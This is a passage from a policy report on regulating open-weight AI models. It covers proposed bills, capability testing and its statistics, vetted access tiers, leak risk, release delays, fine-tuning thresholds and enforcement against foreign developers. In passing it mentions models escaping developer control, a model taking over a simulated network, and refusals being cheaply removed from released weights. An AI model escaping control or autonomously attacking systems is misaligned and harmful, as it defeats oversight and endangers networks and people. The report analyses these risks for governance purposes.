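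| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A need for approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |

Blocking an open-weight model would work only before the developer publishes the weights. The MONITOR Act would therefore affect these models most predictably, because the developer would have to wait for approval even if nobody suspected a danger. It would also raise the free-speech problems of licensing most directly. Under the other two, much depends on whether the regulator learns what a model can do before the developer publishes it.

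The SAFE AI Act's tests would come earliest, since evaluators would examine models before a company used them even internally. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the rest would wait 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues criticise. Open-weight models are two to four months behind closed ones on general tests, so anyone could probably download a model as capable as today's best closed models well before the safety standards applied.

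Liability under the SAFE AI Act would be harder to apply to open weights than to a hosted model. If a downloaded model attacked another company's computers on its own, the original developer might blame whoever fine-tuned it, and the fine-tuner might be impossible to find. The words "unintended actions" also seem to cover what Lessig calls the runaway threat better than they cover the bad man, who intends the attack.

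Anthropic also drafted a bill, which would let the government block a launch that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026)). After Politico published the draft in October, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026)).

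### Making tests decide

Amodei's plan would test every sufficiently capable model for dangerous hacking and biological abilities and for control problems. Anthropic argues that the results should settle whether open models carry more risk and whether developers can reduce it, and that neither question should "be decided in advance".

Choosing which models to examine by their capability is circular, because nobody knows how capable a model is until somebody has tested it. A regulator would need a simpler first step, such as a compute threshold or a short automatic test, to pick out models for the full examination. Developers would have an incentive to design models that narrowly avoid being selected.

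The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) calls a capability threshold with an exemption for smaller developers "the right structure". It also argues that such tests are easier to justify in law than rules about openness, because regulators usually care about foreseeable harm, not licences. But it warns that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost more easily than a small open-source team, and that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone. A closed developer that helped set them would be helping to decide which free competitors could reach the market.

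Choosing the score is hard even for neutral experts. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, from the National Academies of Sciences and the RAND Corporation. Both found that current systems still needed considerable human expertise. The National Academies report concentrated on specialised design tools and was fairly reassuring, while the RAND report looked at general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert performance. Regulators relying on different reports might test different models and set different limits.

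Chance also affects the results. Kimi K3 took over the simulated network in one of ten attempts, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the law banned the release of models that succeed more than a quarter of the time, the testers could not have shown whether Kimi K3 exceeded that limit. A model with a true rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time and might look harmless.

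More attempts would largely solve this. Ten successes in a hundred attempts would narrow the range to roughly 5% to 18%. UK AISI calculated that a long attempt with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so a hundred would cost about $4,600, a tiny fraction of the cost of training. Biology is much harder to test, because a proper test may need novices, laboratories and months of work.

A testing law also needs enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a proposed American testing requirement, which would depend on CAISI, would be effective only if the agency had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The scheme would leave the testing to private assessors, but with only about five frontier laboratories, the institute thinks government testers might be faster and more independent. Open-weight developers would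 add to that number, and fine-tuned versions of their models could add thousands more models to test.

MacCarthy argues that compulsory reviews will be ineffective unless governments ban the models that fail. He calls the existing American programme "voluntary in name only", because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls. That threat is much weaker against a company that has already published its weights.

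### Release to vetted users

A model that fails a test for general release might still be valuable to a vaccine laboratory. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose tiers of access that depend on how well a developer can demonstrate safety:

- Most models would remain open to everyone.
- For a frontier model above a risk threshold but with clear scientific benefits, approved researchers could download the weights. The Centre's examples are UK Biobank and the American genetic database dbGaP, which vet researchers and make them protect the data.
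- Other researchers could work with a model in a sandbox, a closed environment in which they can run experiments but cannot take the weights away.
- Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

Developers could move a model to a more open tier if better tracing or watermarking made release safer. This approach resembles Lessig's view that better protections could make him worry less, and it describes the possible options between free and secret weights in more detail than he does.

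Vetted downloads have already failed once. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights on an internet forum about a week later. The risk grows with every recipient:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each laboratory that receives the weights has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, a developer that gives them to 20 laboratories faces an 18% chance of a leak within a year. With 100 laboratories, the chance is 63%. The developer could lower the risk with security rules, but a university may decline the weights if it has to guard them like a military secret.

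A sandbox is safer because the model file never leaves the operator's servers. It also suits research on how models work, if the operator lets researchers see and change the model's internal numbers. But a hospital that wanted to keep its records in-house would have to send them to the operator's server, and the operator could turn away researchers who were likely to embarrass it.

Vetting could help with legitimate security work that ordinary hosted models refuse. Mishcon de Reya cites testers who have written permission to attack a client's systems, and says that running open weights on their own machines is currently the only reliable way to do some of this work. The firm would prefer tiered access with real accountability. Large security companies would probably pass vetting easily, while an independent researcher in Kenya or a volunteer who maintains a small program might not.

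### Delayed release

A rule could instead require developers to delay a release. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in July 2025 to do more safety work and published gpt-oss the following month, which shows that a short delay is practical when the company wants one. Özcan and colleagues point out that the decision was voluntary and that nobody outside the company had any power over it.

A fixed delay is simple to enforce but has little to do with how dangerous a model is. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed model when its weights came out. A compulsory six-month wait would have put it about eight months behind, even for the many users who want it for office work.

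A regulator could tie the delay to defenders' progress, for example by making it last until maintainers had fixed most of the flaws the model could find. But the delay might never end, since maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by November. Slow repairs could also benefit a closed developer by keeping an open competitor off the market. A sensible rule would set a deadline, after which the government would have to allow the release or prove that it was still too dangerous.

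### Models altered after testing

Testers examine one version of an open-weight model, but people may use thousands of modified versions. Testers can remove the model's safeguards and give it specialist training before they evaluate it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Even testers who do this cannot anticipate every improvement. A year later, somebody might have better training data, a new tool for the model to use, or a cheaper way to run many copies together. A regulator could allow for this by setting the limit below the level it considers dangerous, but a larger margin would keep more harmless models from the public.

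The law could also require a new test after a major change. SB 1047 would have treated a company as a developer if it fine-tuned a covered model using more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the original training compute, which for Llama 3.1 405B would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. These rules would cover a large company that substantially improved someone else's model, but not a person who spent $200 to remove its refusals. A lower threshold would not help much, because a regulator cannot inspect every small change made on a private computer.

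The original developer is therefore the only party a testing law can reliably reach. It may be unfair to hold a company responsible for what a stranger does with its model, but the company knows before publication that it cannot intervene afterward. The law is less unfair if it requires only good testing for foreseeable changes and does not hold the company liable for unexpected ones.

### Developers abroad

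A country can most easily enforce a testing law against companies that have staff, customers and money there. The EU applies its AI Act to foreign developers that offer models in Europe, including open models. But if a foreign company with no European business ignored a fine, the Commission could do little except press European hosts to remove its model.

Developers can also formally withdraw from a market through their license terms. Meta's terms for Llama 4 don't license the model to people who live in the EU or companies based there, probably because of European regulation. Large European companies will respect that restriction, but it won't stop criminals.

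Even friendly governments want different tests. Özcan and colleagues contrast the UK's strong focus on frontier safety with Singapore's interest in particular applications. As an example of what happens without a common standard, they describe how Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no shared test existed to compare the two models' risks.

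Governments can still learn something about a model without a foreign company's consent. If the developer sells hosted access before releasing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, testers abroad can measure the model's abilities and warn people who run hospitals and power grids. These tests may underestimate what the weights will do, because customers of a hosted service usually cannot train away the safeguards. Foreign testers also cannot stop the release if the results are alarming. For this reason, MacCarthy wants China's cooperation, and he suggested starting with the AI safety talks planned for September 2026.
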